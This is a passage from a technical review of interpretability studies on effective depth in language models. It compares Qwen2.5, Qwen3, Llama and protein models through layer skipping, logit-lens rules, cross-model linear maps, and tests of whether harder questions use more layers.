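The Qwen3 models follow this pattern less closely. The 8B and 14B models behave much like the Llama models in the skipping test, although their later layers contribute more, especially at 14B. Csordás and colleagues describe the 32B model as the only one they examined that uses all its layers, with the early layers less important than the late ones. Its early layers hardly build on one another's results from previous tokens. They appear to collect information in the residual stream. From about layer 40 of 64, the model starts to combine this information across tokens, and a single layer moves most of it at once.

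Stretching doesn't predict this difference in layer-wise organisation between members of one family. Depth alone probably doesn't explain it either, because Qwen2.5 32B also has 64 layers and follows the same pattern as the smaller Qwen2.5 models in Hu and colleagues' tests. It is one model, though, and the description comes from looking at heat maps.

### Turning the curves into a number

Hu and colleagues ran these measures on four sizes of Qwen2.5 and defined effective depth by three rules.

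The cosine rule averages the cosines for the whole layer, its attention part and its MLP, and places effective depth where this average turns from negative to positive. The KL rule uses the layer where the divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final prediction drops below half its maximum. The overlap rule uses the first layer where the two predictions share, on average, more than 1.5 of their five most likely tokens (an overlap of 0.3).

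Because they number layers from 0, the ratio for a model with $L$ layers is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{effective depth} + 1}{L}$$

These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, with the ratio in brackets:

| Model | Layers | Cosine rule | KL rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
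| 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

The 7B model has almost five times as many parameters as the 1.5B model, but both have 28 layers and, by the cosine rule, an effective depth of 20. Effective depth rises only in models with more layers, so at least in these models, the increase comes from the number of layers rather than the number of parameters.

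The 7B model, with an effective depth of 20, has 21 layers up to the transition and 7 above it. The 14B model has 33 and 15, and the 32B model has 47 and 17. The 32B model therefore has 36 more layers than the 7B model, and 26 of them (72%) are in the part up to the transition, close to the 75% in the smaller models. Its effective depth would have stayed at 20 if all the added layers had been redundant ones at the top, and would have reached 56 if refining always took seven layers.

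The pattern is less regular from one model size to the next. From 7B to 14B, 12 of the 20 added layers come before the transition, and from 14B to 32B, 14 of the 16 do.

The step from 14B to 32B is the cleanest comparison in the family, since both models have 40 query heads per layer. Hu and colleagues tested three versions of each model on three benchmarks, and the cosine ratio is higher at 32B in all nine cases. The average difference is 0.08, or about five layers out of 64. These nine results are weaker evidence than nine independent ones, because all the versions of a given size descend from the same base model. From 7B to 14B, the ratio of the instruction-tuned models falls on every benchmark. It seems safer to say that the ratio stays within about 0.1 and has no steady trend in these models than to call it "remarkably stable", as Hu and colleagues do.

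Although the transition comes at the same relative depth in both models, the 47 layers before it in the 32B model could include steps that the 21 layers before it in the 7B model lack. Measuring effective depth would not reveal this difference. Csordás and colleagues examined it separately by training linear maps between the activations of two models.

Hu and colleagues conclude more than their numbers support when they write that "wider models gain new capabilities, while deeper models primarily gain precision". They didn't measure capabilities or precision, and the deeper Qwen2.5 models are also wider than the 28-layer ones.

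### Where the numbers are less stable

The base models appear to show a different pattern, in which the larger models use a larger share of their layers. Their cosine ratios on GSM8K are 0.61 at 1.5B, 0.43 at 7B, 0.65 at 14B and 0.73 at 32B. But the two smallest are Qwen2.5-Math models, which had additional training on mathematics, while the other two are general models. The difference between the 7B and 14B models could therefore come from training as easily as from depth. Hu and colleagues chose these four because DeepSeek had used them as starting points for the reasoning models they wanted to compare.

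The 0.43 is also strange because it corresponds to an effective depth of 11, while the same 7B model has an effective depth of 16 on both other benchmarks. A rule based on a change of sign can easily produce jumps like this. If the averaged cosine stays close to zero for several layers, a tiny shift up or down moves the crossing by several layers, even though the layers have hardly changed.

A more basic problem is that a positive cosine doesn't show that feature building has ended. If a layer's contribution has a cosine of 0.1 with the stream, the part that strengthens the existing direction has 10% of the contribution's length, and the part at right angles to it has 99.5%. (The squares of the two shares add up to 1.) The cosine rule counts this layer as refining, even though nearly everything it writes points in a new direction. The sign change is still a reasonable landmark for comparing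 models.

The two logit-lens rules avoid this problem but have others. Hu and colleagues note that these ratios tend to rise mildly with model size. On GSM8K, however, most of the rise in the instruction-tuned models comes between 1.5B and 7B, as the KL ratio goes from 0.82 to 0.93 and the overlap ratio from 0.86 to 0.96. Both models have 28 layers, so extra depth can't be the cause. From 7B to 32B, the ratios hardly change.

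One possible cause is a design difference that also separates Qwen3 4B from Qwen3 8B. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the 1.5B model uses the same matrix for embedding and prediction, but the 7B and larger models don't. The logit lens depends on the output matrix, so this difference could well affect its results. The 7B model is also much wider than the 1.5B model.

The 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained to reason in long chains of thought has the strangest result. The KL rule puts its effective depth at 1 on GSM8K, a ratio of 0.07, but at 20 and 24 on the other two benchmarks. The model surely doesn't finish its computation on a maths problem by its second layer. The low figure probably arises because the rule depends on the highest divergence. If the divergence is unusually high in the very first layers, the next value can fall below half of that peak long before the prediction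 has settled.

Hu and colleagues write that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are simple and somewhat unstable, and they call for more robust and better validated ones. Their table gives a single value for each model, benchmark and rule, with no estimate of error, so the best guide to the noise is how much the values differ between rows that should agree. For the cosine rule, they can differ by four or five layers.

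The rules also give different estimates of how much of a model is in use. For the 14B instruction-tuned model, effective depth on GSM8K is 32, 41 or 45 out of 48 layers, depending on the rule. The cosine rule places about 30% of the model after the transition, and the overlap rule only 4%. Hu and colleagues conclude from the whole set that models underuse their depth. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) applies the same overlap rule to questions about tables and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion, that the task needs deep processing, because most models settle on their predictions at 75–90% of their depth. Comparisons between models are easier to defend than claims about how many layers any one model wastes, since the same arbitrary threshold applies to every model.

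In the remaining tests, which have no thresholds, Hu and colleagues skipped layers, erased token vectors and used integrated gradients, a method that traces a prediction back to the activations in each layer. In all of these tests, the influence of a layer declined markedly in the second half of the model, and the decline appeared to come at a similar relative depth in all four sizes. Hu and colleagues show these results as curves but give no numbers.

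### Models trained for long chains of thought

Models trained to reason in long chains of thought solve much harder problems than the models they start from, and this training may also teach them to make better use of their layers at each token. Hu and colleagues looked for this effect in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 base models on text written by its reasoning model, R1.

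The study found no significant difference in effective depth between the base models and their reasoning versions. Four sizes and three benchmarks give 12 comparisons. By the cosine rule, the effective depth is identical in six, higher for the reasoning version in three and lower in three. The biggest increase, of five layers, comes from the unusual value of 11 for the 7B Math model, and the biggest decrease is four layers, at 32B. On GSM8K, the reasoning versions have a lower effective depth than the ordinary instruction-tuned models at every size, by two to four layers.

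Hu and colleagues infer that the better reasoning comes from working over longer sequences. This makes sense because each token a transformer writes lets it feed a late result back into its first layer. But they compared effective depth and did not test what causes the improvement. A model could also improve by computing more useful features in the same layers, before the same transition point.

Distillation may be too light an intervention to move the transition. In a small experiment, Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. The skipping test suggested that the model now used many more layers, but in individual examples the effect was mostly confined to the last one or two tokens before the answer. The erasure test showed no significant change. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* also reports that fine-tuning on tables hardly changes effective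 depth, and suggests that pretraining largely fixes what each layer does. If so, the distilled models show that reasoning can improve without a change in effective depth, but we can't infer from them what would happen in a model that learned to reason from the start.

### Protein language models from 35 million to 15 billion parameters

Results from the skipping test are less consistent across sizes in protein language models, which are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 26 of these models from seven families.

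Many of these models fill in hidden amino acids using the whole sequence instead of working from left to right, so there are no later tokens to measure. For these models, Siji and colleagues hid 15% of the amino acids and skipped a layer at a random selection of positions. They measured the change at the hidden positions where the layer had not been skipped. They did this four times for each of 40 proteins and kept the largest effect. Like the original, this version tests whether other positions use what a layer has computed.

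In the ESM2 family, late layers already have a weaker effect than early ones at 35 million parameters. The difference is clear from 150 million and grows with scale. At 15 billion, skipping many of the layers in the second half barely affects the layers that follow. Siji and colleagues describe the sensitivity as increasingly concentrated in the early-to-middle layers.

If the effective depth ratio were constant, we would not expect the pattern to strengthen with scale. If larger models only stretched the same computation over more layers, their heat maps should look like those of smaller models when drawn to the same height. The stronger pattern means either that the influential layers make up a smaller share of the larger models, or that their share is the same and they contrast more with the other layers. Siji and colleagues show heat maps but don't calculate an effective depth, so it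 is hard to tell which.

Depth is also a doubtful explanation. ESM2 has 12 layers at 35 million parameters, 30 at 150 million, 33 at 650 million and 36 at 3 billion. The number of layers therefore grows by only a fifth during the twentyfold increase from 150 million to 3 billion parameters.

The same reservation applies to a test of how useful each layer's predictions are. Siji and colleagues used each layer's predictions to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared the rankings with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In the smaller ESM2 models, the rankings improved fairly steadily towards the last layer. In models with 650 million parameters or more, they were already good by the middle layers and improved little near the end. This change appears between a model with 30 layers and one with 33, which suggests that it comes from width or total size rather than depth.

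The other families mostly show the same pattern as ESM2, but they differ in how scale affects it. The pattern gets clearer with size in DPLM, a diffusion model, and in ProGen2, which predicts amino acids from left to right as a language model predicts words. In DPLM2, which also handles protein structure, the pattern looks similar at all sizes. ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts family, has the pattern too, but it doesn't get clearer with scale. Siji and colleagues suggest that the mixture-of-experts design might help a model use its depth, but this is tentative because they have only one such family.

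Siji and colleagues also correct a weakness in the logit lens that Hu and colleagues used. The plain logit lens assumes that intermediate vectors are already in the format that the output matrix requires. If a middle layer holds the right answer in another format, the lens doesn't detect it and the estimate of effective depth is too high. For their main analysis, Siji and colleagues used the tuned lens, which adds a small trained linear adapter for each layer to translate its vectors first. With this correction, the most likely amino acid often matched the final prediction from fairly early layers, while the rest of the distribution kept changing until late. Agreement is much easier with about 20 amino acids than with the many thousands of tokens in Qwen2.5, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But a format mismatch could also explain some of the high logit-lens ratios in Qwen2.5.

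The clearest exception is ESM3, which learns from the sequence, structure and function of proteins together. Its weakest layers are near the bottom. The model represents a protein's sequence and structure similarly through the first 60% of its layers, after which the two representations diverge. Siji and colleagues suspect that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form and that the main computation starts later. Only the 1.4-billion-parameter version is public, so nobody outside the company can check whether the larger versions divide their layers the same way.

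## Predicting a 48-layer model's activations from a 28-layer one

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a deeper model's layers perform the same computations as a shallower one's by measuring how well the activations of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, predict those of Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the 14B model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one than one that does entirely new computations.

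### A linear map for every pair of layers

For each layer $m$ of the small model and each layer $l$ of the large one, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map $f_{lm}$. It takes the small model's residual stream at a token and predicts the large model's residual stream at the same token, with each entry of the prediction a weighted sum of the entries it receives. There are 28 × 48 = 1,344 such maps, and training them took 80 GPU-days. The score for each map is its relative error,

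$$\frac{\|h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\|_2}{\|h_l^{14B}\|_2}$$

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction no better than a vector of zeros.

The two models must share a tokenizer because the maps pair vectors token by token. If one model split "unhappiness" into two tokens and the other into three, their vectors would not pair one to one. The models should also be trained independently. A small model trained on the large model's outputs might resemble it for that reason, and the resemblance would be weak evidence about what depth does.

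Csordás and colleagues chose Qwen2.5 over the newer Qwen3 because it offered a bigger difference in depth between two models small enough to fit on one GPU.

### The pattern each hypothesis predicts

If the 14B model stretches the smaller model's computation evenly over its 48 layers, each of the smaller model's 28 layers corresponds to about 1.7 layers of the large one. Layers 7, 14 and 21 should then best predict layers 12, 24 and 36, respectively. On a heat map of the prediction errors, the lowest values would form a diagonal from corner to corner.

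If the larger model does something new, Csordás and colleagues expect the results to be hard to predict from any layer of the small model. The number of predictable layers should then be close to 28. Redundant layers would leave other traces, depending on where they are:

| What the 20 extra layers do | Best match for layer 14 of the 1.5B model | What else the map should show |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch every stage evenly | About layer 24 | Low errors along the whole diagonal |
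| New work after the old work | About layer 14 | Layers 29 to 48 hard to predict |
| Very little, near the top | About layer 14 | Layers 29 to 48 about as easy to predict as layer 28 |
| Very little, scattered evenly | About layer 24 | Small groups of layers with almost equal errors |

Csordás and colleagues found a clear diagonal. They found some ranges of layers easier to predict than others, but don't name the ranges or give the errors as numbers. The missing numbers matter less here than for the Qwen3 head maps, because the ten-row gap between layers 14 and 24 is easy to see.

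The diagonal is evidence against the idea that the 14B model repeats the small model's computation in its first 28 layers and then either computes something further or does little in the remaining 20. It fits the small model's computation being stretched evenly across all 48 layers, but it fits redundant layers scattered evenly through the model just as well. It would also fit a model whose extra layers average out one another's errors, which is the explanation *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) gives.

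### Whether accumulation alone could produce the diagonal

Because the residual stream is a running sum, its vectors at neighbouring layers of one model are similar whatever those layers compute. If every layer added a vector of the same length in a direction unrelated to the others, the cosine similarity between the stream after layer $l$ and after a later layer $m$ would be about $\sqrt{l/m}$. That is 0.98 for layers 24 and 25, and still 0.71 for layers 24 and 48.

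*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) derives a similar result for a measure of how many distinct states a model's layers pass through. If $L$ layers make unrelated contributions, the count is $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 at any depth. High similarity between layers is therefore not direct evidence that a model underuses them. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) compared layers within single real models, including Qwen2.5 14B, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. It reports blocks of similar layers, and high similarity even between early and late ones.

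Accumulation makes the diagonal blurry, since a layer that predicts layer 24 well will also predict layers 23 and 25 well. But accumulation doesn't explain where the diagonal lies. If the two models added unrelated things to their streams, they would mainly share the input token. The small model's early layers, where the token makes up most of the vector, would probably be the best predictors of every layer in the large model. The heat map would show a stripe along one edge instead of a diagonal.

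A stronger version of the objection is that both models start from the same token and are trained to predict the next one. If each model's residual stream drifted steadily from that start to that end, layers halfway up would match regardless of the route each model took. Lad and colleagues' probes give some reason to doubt that the middle layers are only a blend of the two ends, since word senses were easiest to read from the middle. But the linear maps alone can't rule out this kind of drift.

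Linear maps between two models do not always produce a clear diagonal, with the best fit at matching depths. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, fitted linear maps between all layers of two 32-layer models, a version of Pythia, which is a transformer, and a version of RWKV, which is a recurrent network. The two share a tokenizer and have vectors of the same size. Maps explained 87% of the variance between layers at the same depth and 84% between layers at different depths. The layer with the same number was the best match in only 3 of 32 cases. Since a linear map can fit well between almost any two layers, a low error at matching depths is weak evidence that those layers correspond unless errors elsewhere are clearly higher. They appear to be higher in Qwen2.5, although two Qwen2.5 models differ much less than Pythia and RWKV do.

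### What a good fit can miss

Two models can hold the same information without computing it in the same way. Suppose one model adds 27 and 58 by carrying digits, while another combines a rough estimate with the correct last digit. Both end up with a representation of 85, and a linear map could translate one into the other. The diagonal is better evidence of a shared method than a single match like this, because it covers all the layers. Different methods would usually have different intermediate results, which should be harder to translate.

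This reply holds only if the intermediate results are large enough to affect the error. With a relative error of 0.3, the part of the vector that the map misses has 9% of the squared length, which could easily include a new inference. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) shows that a small remainder can matter, though only for layers within one model. It approximates each layer's update with a simple map that works on one token at a time. The approximation points in nearly the same direction as the full update, but the size of what it misses correlates strongly with deviations in the model's output.

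If the 14B model had a substantial new stage, the errors should rise in the layers where the stage takes place, and the diagonal should bend around them. The ranges that Csordás and colleagues found harder to predict are therefore the first place to look for new computation. But it is difficult to compare ranges, because the error formula doesn't subtract the average direction that a layer's vectors share. If every vector at some layer had a cosine of 0.95 with the average direction, a map that predicted only that direction, at the right length, would have an error of about 0.31 without carrying any information about the token. Some ranges may be easy to predict for this reason alone. The diagonal is less affected, because all 28 maps that predict a given layer benefit from the same average.

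The choice of text also matters. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version by measuring how much each layer's nearest neighbours overlapped. The two models matched at all depths on ordinary web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction following. A comparison on general text can therefore miss a difference that appears only on the task where the models behave differently. The 14B model's extra reasoning ability might be such a difference.

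A more demanding test, called stitching, would run the first 14 layers of the 1.5B model, translate the result, and feed the predicted vector into the last 24 layers of the 14B model. If the combined model solved problems that the 1.5B model can't, the small model's middle layer would contain enough for the large model to build on. If it failed where the 14B model succeeds, the translated vector would be missing something that matters. Kotama and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with stitching transformers within one model series.

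Kotama and colleagues' stitched models, which used a small trained network as the translator, show that a close fit between activations doesn't guarantee that the combined model works well. With the first 5 layers from Pythia and the other 27 from RWKV, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was not significantly different from that of RWKV alone. But no combination matched Pythia, the stronger of the two, and all did much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found a stricter limit for linear maps between Qwen and Llama models. When it generated answers from the translated vectors, the maps worked only near the last layers. Moving one block further back reduced accuracy from 70 to 67 in one direction and from 58 to 0 in the other. This test uses the target model's output matrix to read answers, so it favours vectors already close to their final form. The maps' failure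 at earlier layers is therefore weak evidence against shared computation in the middle layers.

### One pair of models, with different widths

The 14B model is also much wider than the 1.5B model. A linear map's output can't have more independent directions than its input, so the map may be unable to predict part of the wider model's vector, whatever the two models compute. This should raise the errors, but it doesn't obviously explain why the lowest ones lie on a diagonal.

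*Wiring Beats Blending* (Yenugula, 2026) examined width separately by predicting Pythia 410M's activations from Pythia 1.4B's. Both models have 24 layers and were trained on the same data. Linear maps between corresponding layers explained 84% of the variance on held-out text, so a difference in width doesn't destroy the linear relationship. However, the prediction runs from the wider model to the narrower one and uses activations averaged over whole passages, which hides differences between tokens. The paper also compared layers by CKA, a similarity score. Scores were so uniformly high in the middle layers that only 12.5% of layers were most similar to the layer at the same depth. Scores of this kind are too coarse to settle which layers correspond.

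Qwen2.5 offers two controls. Maps between the equally deep 1.5B and 7B models would show how a difference in width affects the diagonal. Maps between the 3B and 7B models would show whether relative depth still predicts the best match when the larger model is the shallower one. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair, because of the cost, and call for tests on different and deeper models. Another pair might well give different results, since in their layer-skipping experiments Qwen3 32B didn't follow the pattern of the smaller Qwen3 models.

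### Nearest neighbours in models of different depth

Wolfram and Schein provide the broadest independent check, since their 24 models have between 16 and 80 layers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token. For every text and layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. They measured the similarity of two layers as the average share of these neighbours that the layers have in common, which would be about 0.5% by chance. The method doesn't need a trained map or a shared tokenizer.

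For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten nearest neighbours. Layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. Across all pairs of models, the most similar layers were at roughly proportional depths. Middle layers matched as well as those near the ends.

Wolfram and Schein also tested whether the resemblance between adjacent layers could explain the diagonal. They cut each grid of similarities into blocks of five by five layers and shuffled the blocks, which keeps local resemblance but destroys any larger pattern. For every pair of models, the real grid had higher similarity near the diagonal than the shuffled ones (p ≤ 0.005). On random strings of characters, the models still had nearest neighbours in common, but the diagonal disappeared, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

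The test does little to distinguish stretching from one-to-one layer matching, because "near the diagonal" covers a wide band when the models differ in depth. For models of 28 and 48 layers, layer 14 of the smaller one would count as matching any layer from 14 to 34 of the larger, which includes both the one-to-one match at layer 14 and the proportional match at layer 24. The evidence for proportional depth comes instead from plots of each layer's best match. Wolfram and Schein say these matches never stray far from proportionality.

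Wolfram and Schein also describe a pattern that doesn't fit this claim well. Between Mistral 7B, with 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B, with 80, the early layers correspond almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller. They write that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match in this way. If layer 15 of 32 matched layer 15 of 80, the relative depths would be 0.47 and 0.19, which are far from equal. They suggest that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, and that the middle layers do more abstract and optional work that a small model can compress. A deeper model would then keep its stages in the same order but use a larger share of its layers for the middle ones.

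Wolfram and Schein's collection includes models of different sizes from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 with 32 and 80 layers and Gemma 2 with 26, 42 and 46, but no Qwen models. These same-family pairs passed the test, as did all the others, but Wolfram and Schein don't analyse them separately. They also cite Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), who found a diagonal between the base and large versions of BERT, an early transformer from Google.

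Two more recent studies cover many models but don't isolate the effect of depth within a family. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 207 pairs of language models, all from different families, at matching relative depths. It therefore assumes that layers at the same relative depth correspond, which a test of stretching has to establish. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) includes several sizes of Qwen2.5 among its 14 models, but averages its similarity scores over all 91 pairs. It also lists the 14B model as having 40 layers instead of 48.

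## Whether larger models use more layers for harder questions

A larger model might use some of its layers only when a question takes many steps. Linear maps between two models' activations on the same text could easily miss this. A more direct test is to give one model easy and hard questions and compare which layers it uses. If the model takes one step at a time and doesn't write down intermediate results, it should use later layers for a four-step question than for a two-step one.

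If larger models reason better because they have more layers, the difference between how many layers they use for easy and hard questions should grow with depth. Few experiments address this, because researchers still disagree about whether pretrained models show any such difference.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues reduced their layer-skipping test to a single number. For each layer $l$, they took the largest change that skipping it caused in each later layer at later tokens, and averaged these changes over the later layers. The result is the layer's importance, $e_l$. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

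$$d = \frac{\sum_{l} l \, e_l}{\sum_{m} e_m}$$

If only layer 10 mattered, $d$ would be 10. The score rises when the importance shifts towards later layers.

The depth score of Llama 3.1 70B didn't depend on the difficulty level of problems in MATH or on the number of hops in MQuAKE, a benchmark of factual questions that chain several facts together. Each link in the chain is a hop, so asking for the capital of the country where an author was born takes two hops. The test used 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of hops. Llama 3.1 8B and the 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models gave the same result. The five models have between 32 and 80 layers, and the deeper ones showed no more sign of using extra layers for harder questions than the shallower ones.

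However, the score can stay the same when the number of layers used changes, because it only gives an average position. If layers 20 to 30 are equally important on an easy question and layers 10 to 40 on a hard one, $d$ is 25 both times, although the hard question uses almost three times as many layers. Csordás and colleagues also plotted importance layer by layer and saw no increase in the importance of later layers on harder questions. That rules out a large expansion into later layers, but they don't discuss whether harder questions use early layers more.

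### Erasing one token at a time

Residual erasure, the test described earlier that replaces one token's vector with an uninformative average, can also show whether a model does the later steps of answering a question in later layers.

A model that works out (4 + 3) × 2 step by step doesn't need the 2 until it has the sum, so erasing the 2 should still affect the answer in layers where erasing the 4 no longer does. Csordás and colleagues found no such delay in Llama 3.1 8B or 70B. In their arithmetic question, all the tokens stopped mattering at about the same point, near the middle of the model. The results for the two-hop question were less clear, but showed no sign of a later step in the second half. In the Qwen3 models, the question's tokens mattered for more of the layers, but for about the same number whichever step a token belonged to.

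Erasure shows when information leaves a token's position, but the model may not use that information until later. Attention could copy all three numbers to the answer's position in one layer, and the model could then compute the sum and the product there, one after the other. In the Llama models, however, both steps would then happen in the second half of the network, where the skipping test suggests that layers hardly build on one another.

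### Everyday text, school maths and contest maths

Hu and colleagues compared effective depth across three benchmarks, using the same Qwen2.5 models in which they had compared it by model size. HellaSwag tests whether a model can sensibly continue a short everyday text, GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and AIME24 comes from a contest for strong high-school students. The researchers concluded that effective depth is largely the same on all three.

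Averaging their cosine-rule results over the three versions of each model (base, instruction-tuned and distilled from R1) gives these transition layers:

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 7B | 28 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| 14B | 48 | 26.7 | 30.7 | 30.0 |
| 32B | 64 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 45.0 |

In the two deeper models, the transition comes two to four layers later on maths than on HellaSwag, a small effect that Hu and colleagues don't discuss. In the 28-layer models, the difference is at most one layer. The effect seems to depend on the kind of text rather than its difficulty, because the transition comes no later, give or take a layer, on AIME24's contest problems than on GSM8K's far easier grade-school ones. It also depends on the rule used to locate the transition. By the KL rule, the transition comes one or two layers earlier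 on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in all three versions of the 32B model.

### Chains of family relations

The best evidence for the other side comes from Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* They tested models on short family stories in which each sentence states one relation. In a two-hop story, for example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The longest stories in the main test have ten hops. Every story ends just before the answer, which is always one of 14 single-token words, such as "aunt" or "grandson", so the model can't write out intermediate steps and the researchers know exactly which token to examine.

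They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama models, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories for each number of hops. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token and recorded the total probability of the 14 family words and whether the most likely token was the right answer.

In all the models, family words become highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The point differs between model families but is fairly consistent within each one, though less so in Pythia, as we would expect if larger models stretched the same stages over more layers. In almost all the models, the probability of family words then dips in the last layers. The most extreme case is Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14B model from Microsoft, which answers up to 50% of the ten-hop stories correctly at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where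 its top prediction is often a blank line to fill in.

In most of the smaller models, the curves for easy and hard stories start to rise at the same layer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the curves for easy stories start to rise several layers earlier than those for hard stories. Curth and colleagues infer that these larger models need fewer layers for easier stories.

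We can learn little from this about the effect of depth. Qwen2.5 7B is no deeper than the 1.5B model and is shallower than the 3B model, which isn't named among the models that show the pattern. Qwen2 7B also has the same number of layers as Qwen2 1.5B, and Llama 3.1 8B has only four more than Llama 3.2 3B. The Phi models do get deeper, from 24 to 40 layers, but they also get much wider and differ in training. So the pattern seems to be related to the number of parameters, or to ability, at least as much as to depth.

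### Following one relation through the model

The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but not how the information got there, so Curth and colleagues used activation patching. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model changed its prediction. Then, as the model processed the changed story, they replaced one vector, at one token and one layer, with the corresponding vector from the original story and checked whether the original prediction came back.

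Let $g$ be the model's score for the original prediction minus its score for the new one. The measure of recovery is

$$R = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{changed}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{changed}}}\right\}$$

which is 0 if the copied vector does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the difference. At the changed word, recovery starts near 1 and falls as the information moves on to other tokens. At the last token it starts near 0 and rises as the information arrives. The layers in between, where recovery is low at both places, are those in which the model is combining information across tokens.

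In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer, so the pretrained models appear to use more layers to combine it. Because the extra layers are early ones, a depth score would not rise and might fall. The result is therefore consistent with the flat scores on MQuAKE, but it conflicts with the simple expectation that models use later layers for harder questions.

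The longer stories in this test also may not have been harder. The original stories contained only brothers and sisters, which kept the answers to single tokens but made the chain nearly trivial, since a sister's brother's brother is still a brother. When Curth and colleagues repeated the test with more varied relations, information again left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer arrived earlier at the last token. Longer stories also have more tokens that can pick up the changed relation and pass it on, so restoring a single position would stop working sooner even if the model took no extra steps. Each condition had at most 30 stories.

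### After training on the stories

Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories using two methods, which gave very different results. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA trains small additions to some of them, here only in the attention parts. Every model learned to solve new stories of the lengths it had trained on.

With full fine-tuning, the models behaved much as the theory predicts. Correct answers to longer chains became readable at later layers, most clearly in the larger models. Patching showed that these models combined information across tokens over much more of their depth than before fine-tuning. With LoRA, answers became readable at about the same depth regardless of chain length. But patching showed that models from both kinds of training began combining information earlier and finished later on longer chains.

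Full fine-tuning left the models unusable as language models. It raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, from 15.6 to more than 1,000, whereas LoRA raised it only to 15.7. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model can't free its early layers for reasoning because it needs them for detokenization. The fully fine-tuned models had no such constraint, so they are evidence of what a stack of layers can learn to do rather than of what language models normally do.

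The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in their training, but the LoRA models did not. This may be because a model that has learned to use all its layers on ten hops has none left for the eleventh. However, the families in these stories span only three generations, so longer stories contain more siblings and may allow shortcuts. The LoRA models might therefore have done as well without following a longer chain.

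### Early guesses and later revision

The layer at which a word becomes readable also depends on how common the word is. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to read predictions from every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English text made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the last layer. Little context is available at the first layer, so the best prediction there is a common word like "the".

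Later layers replaced about 60–80% of these guesses across the models. To check that the lens itself wasn't biased towards common words, Gupta and colleagues trained a version that updated on the most common token a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the early predictions.

They also report that easier predictions need fewer layers. When the model's final choice was a word like "the" or "a", that word first became the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. In factual answers of three tokens, the correct first token became Pythia 6.9B's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict from the earlier ones, as "City" is after "New York".

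Part of this follows from the early guessing. If the first layers predict "the" almost regardless of the text, they will be right whenever the answer is "the", without computing anything about the sentence. Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the last time a word became the top prediction, rather than the first time, which makes lucky guesses a less complete explanation. The result for factual answers is more convincing because the early layers don't predict names by default.

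On multiple-choice questions, the models ranked the permitted answers (such as A, B, C and D) highest by the end of roughly the first half of their layers, then chose between them in the second half. The researchers confirmed this without the lens, using a patching experiment. They copied the vector at the answer position from a question about sentiment into a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

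This agrees with the results from the family stories, where the models settle on the right kind of word well before the last layer. The second half of a model therefore does more than smooth probabilities, because it chooses between A and B, which is the actual task. But the four models come from different families and generations, so comparing them doesn't show whether a larger model separates easy from hard predictions more than a smaller one does.

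### Why the results differ

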